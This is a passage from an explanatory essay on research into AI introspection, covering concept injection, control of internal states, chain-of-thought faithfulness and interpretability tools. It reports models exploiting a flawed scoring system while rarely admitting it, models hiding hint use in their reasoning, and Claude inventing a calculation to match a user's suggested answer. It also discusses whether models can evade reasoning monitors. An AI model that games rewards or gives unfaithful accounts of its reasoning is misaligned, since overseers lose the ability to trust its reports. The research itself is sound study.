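| The injection makes the model say "yes" to anything | Inject the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" | No increase in "yes" answers |
| The model claims a thought as an excuse to mention bread | Invite it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | Detection on 18% of 50 trials, about as before |
| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random patterns | Detection on 9 of 100 trials, and only at greater strength |

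Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting it. An injected bread pattern makes a model more likely to say "bread" in any conversation, so a model that has noticed something odd may name it correctly by saying the first word that comes up. Lindsey accepts this and treats detection as the result to explain.

The ability also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, the model appeared to notice the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

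Another experiment tested whether the model would introspect without being asked to. Lindsey wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. But if he had injected the bread pattern before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say, which Lindsey had falsified by injecting the pattern.

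### What the model has noticed

Outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations, so later experiments mostly use open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test on two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the control trials. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 percent. But neither identified the concept correctly more than 14 percent of the time at any layer.

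Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partly detected the injected concept, their mistakes should have resembled it, perhaps "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in an ordinary word. They compare this to a well-known account of human introspection, in which people notice something in their own thinking but make up the explanation afterwards.

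In their controls, injections at many layers made the models just as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said in 29 percent of answers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so some of the detection is real, but part of the detection rate comes from a general tendency to say "yes" to strange questions.

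Other work suggests that a model's responses do carry information about the injected concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested an open model with nine possible injections and found that its responses carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which one it had received, roughly half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify it every time. Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection may have made the right word more probable without the model recognising anything. The results also varied with the instructions. A document about introspection cut the accuracy of one Llama model from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, while a similar document helped Qwen models.

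*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how detection works in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Parts of the model that the paper calls gates push it to answer "no" by default. Other parts in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the gates off. Naming the concept relies mostly on different parts in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion.

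Gemma had this ability only after its later training. Before that, it claimed to detect a thought about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In another open model, the ability first appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When the experimenters removed the part of Gemma that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. So if a model denies noticing anything, that is only weak evidence that nothing in it has responded.

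### Tampering or just something odd

Singh and colleagues made a different objection, that a model may detect something odd without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. They added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Given only two answers to choose from, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. Given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, they still could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

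This is good evidence that the models do not recognise tampering as such, but weaker evidence against the causal claim. A strange prompt also changes a model's activations, so a report that something unusual is going on could depend on the activations whether the cause is a prompt or tampering. Singh and colleagues accept that the injection test requires access to internal states, but argue that it does not show self-monitoring, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the values were too large would also pass.

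They raised a more basic problem with other tests, in which the experimenter sorts examples by the model's activations and the model has to learn the sorting. The groups can be predicted without access to the activations. One such test used questions like "The capital of France is" alongside false evidence for Rome, and sorted them into three groups by how strongly the model's internal state favoured each answer. In one version, Llama 3 70B predicted the group correctly 46 percent of the time, while a simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time.

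*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore argues that accurate reports are often not enough to establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence of the process that produces them.

A causal link in one experiment also does not mean that a model will report other states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the experimenter induced an internal "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable where the model formed its answer. After training, the model could name the state without error. Without that training, it almost never mentioned the state, and no way of asking produced more reports of pain than the controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

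The trained version suggests that one way to improve a model's self-knowledge is to teach it to report its states one at a time. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may install a new mechanism for that task instead of revealing a general ability. Such a mechanism might be enough for someone who wants reliable reports, but the model would report only the states it was trained to report.

### Controlling an internal state

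Lindsey also tested whether a model could change its state on request. He asked it to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how strongly its activations resembled the aquarium pattern. The resemblance was clear when he told the model to think about aquariums. It was weaker when he told it not to, but still stronger than for other words. Promising the model a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling it to.

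In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer and had no real effect on the copied sentence. A model can therefore hold a concept in its activations without writing about it. Every model in the experiment showed some control, even those that were poor at detecting injections, so control may not depend on introspection.

Much of the effect has a simple explanation. Models routinely carry information from earlier text forward, so the word "aquariums" in the instruction will leave traces in later activations. This doesn't explain the difference between "think" and "don't think", but that difference may come from the same mechanism that lets a model write about a topic on request. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier experiment on control, whose results they say could come from a model's ordinary ability to steer what it writes.

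This is a slight form of power over oneself. The model cannot choose an arbitrary state and enter it, and the change lasts only while it processes the text. It also did not decide to think about aquariums, since the instruction came from someone else.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this text accurately records how the models reach their conclusions. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and an accurate account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

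Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In another experiment, a flawed scoring system rewarded models for choosing wrong answers. The models learned to choose those answers in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Researchers using the tools that revealed how Claude adds have also found it inventing its reasoning. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer as 4. Claude could not calculate this cosine, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as if it had calculated the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Claude changed the cosine to fit. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, its internal steps matched the ones it wrote, and a wrong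 suggestion did not change the result.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when a model needs it to solve a problem, as Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in "When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors" (2025). A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so the text may be only a justification added afterwards. But if a problem is too hard to solve without notes, the notes have to contain some of the work. Even then, the calculation that produced each word remains hidden, as in the addition of 36 and 59.

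### Learning the mechanism from outside tools

A model may be able to report only part of its own processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) identifies a set of internal representations that a model can report, hold in mind on request and use in reasoning it doesn't write out. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who reviewed the work while it was in progress, locate these representations in a band of the model's middle layers. If the paths that add 36 and 59 lie outside this set, the model will not be able to report them when asked, however honest it is.

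A model could still learn about its mechanism as the Anthropic researchers did, with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal calculations. Someone could give it a diagram of the paths it used to add 36 and 59, and it could correct its claim that it carried the 1. This would not be introspection, because the model could study a diagram of another model just as easily. But the definitions of "autopotent" and "autoscient" do not require knowledge to come from introspection. Bostrom's superb neuroscientist, too, would have learned about brains mostly from instruments.

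Such knowledge can show which change will produce a desired effect. The part of Claude that adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active when Claude completes certain references to scientific journals, where it helps work out the year from the volume number. In one reference, the model predicted 1995. When researchers replaced this part's activity with that of the part that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction became 1998, as they expected from the diagram. This finding is somewhat like the clerk's note about byte 412, but it covers only one digit in one kind of calculation.

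Current tools reveal very little of a whole model. Anthropic said in 2025 that the tools captured only a fraction of the calculation even for short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours a prompt, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of full-time work. AI systems could do some of this work, and a model might eventually study itself much faster than people can study it.

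The model would then have to trust the tools. Anthropic also warned that some of the mechanisms the tools show may be products of the method rather than features of the model. Someone has to interpret the parts of a diagram to give them labels such as "sum near 92", and a part may not have its usual role in every text. The diagram also describes a past calculation, and the model may add another pair of numbers differently.

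Some newer tools use a language model to translate activations into words, which again raises the problem that a description can be plausible but wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that a translator can pass standard tests of these tools without any access to the activations. The language model can guess from the surrounding text what the activations probably represent. The review also concludes that a model sometimes has an advantage in interpreting itself, but not universally or reliably.

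If one model runs the tool, writes the labels and reads the results, an error in its judgement could affect all three. The best check is to predict what a change will do and then make the change, as the researchers did with the journal reference, because the year the model outputs does not depend on anyone's labels. But a model that tested itself this way would be running with part of itself altered, so it would do better to experiment on a copy and compare the copy's answers with its own.
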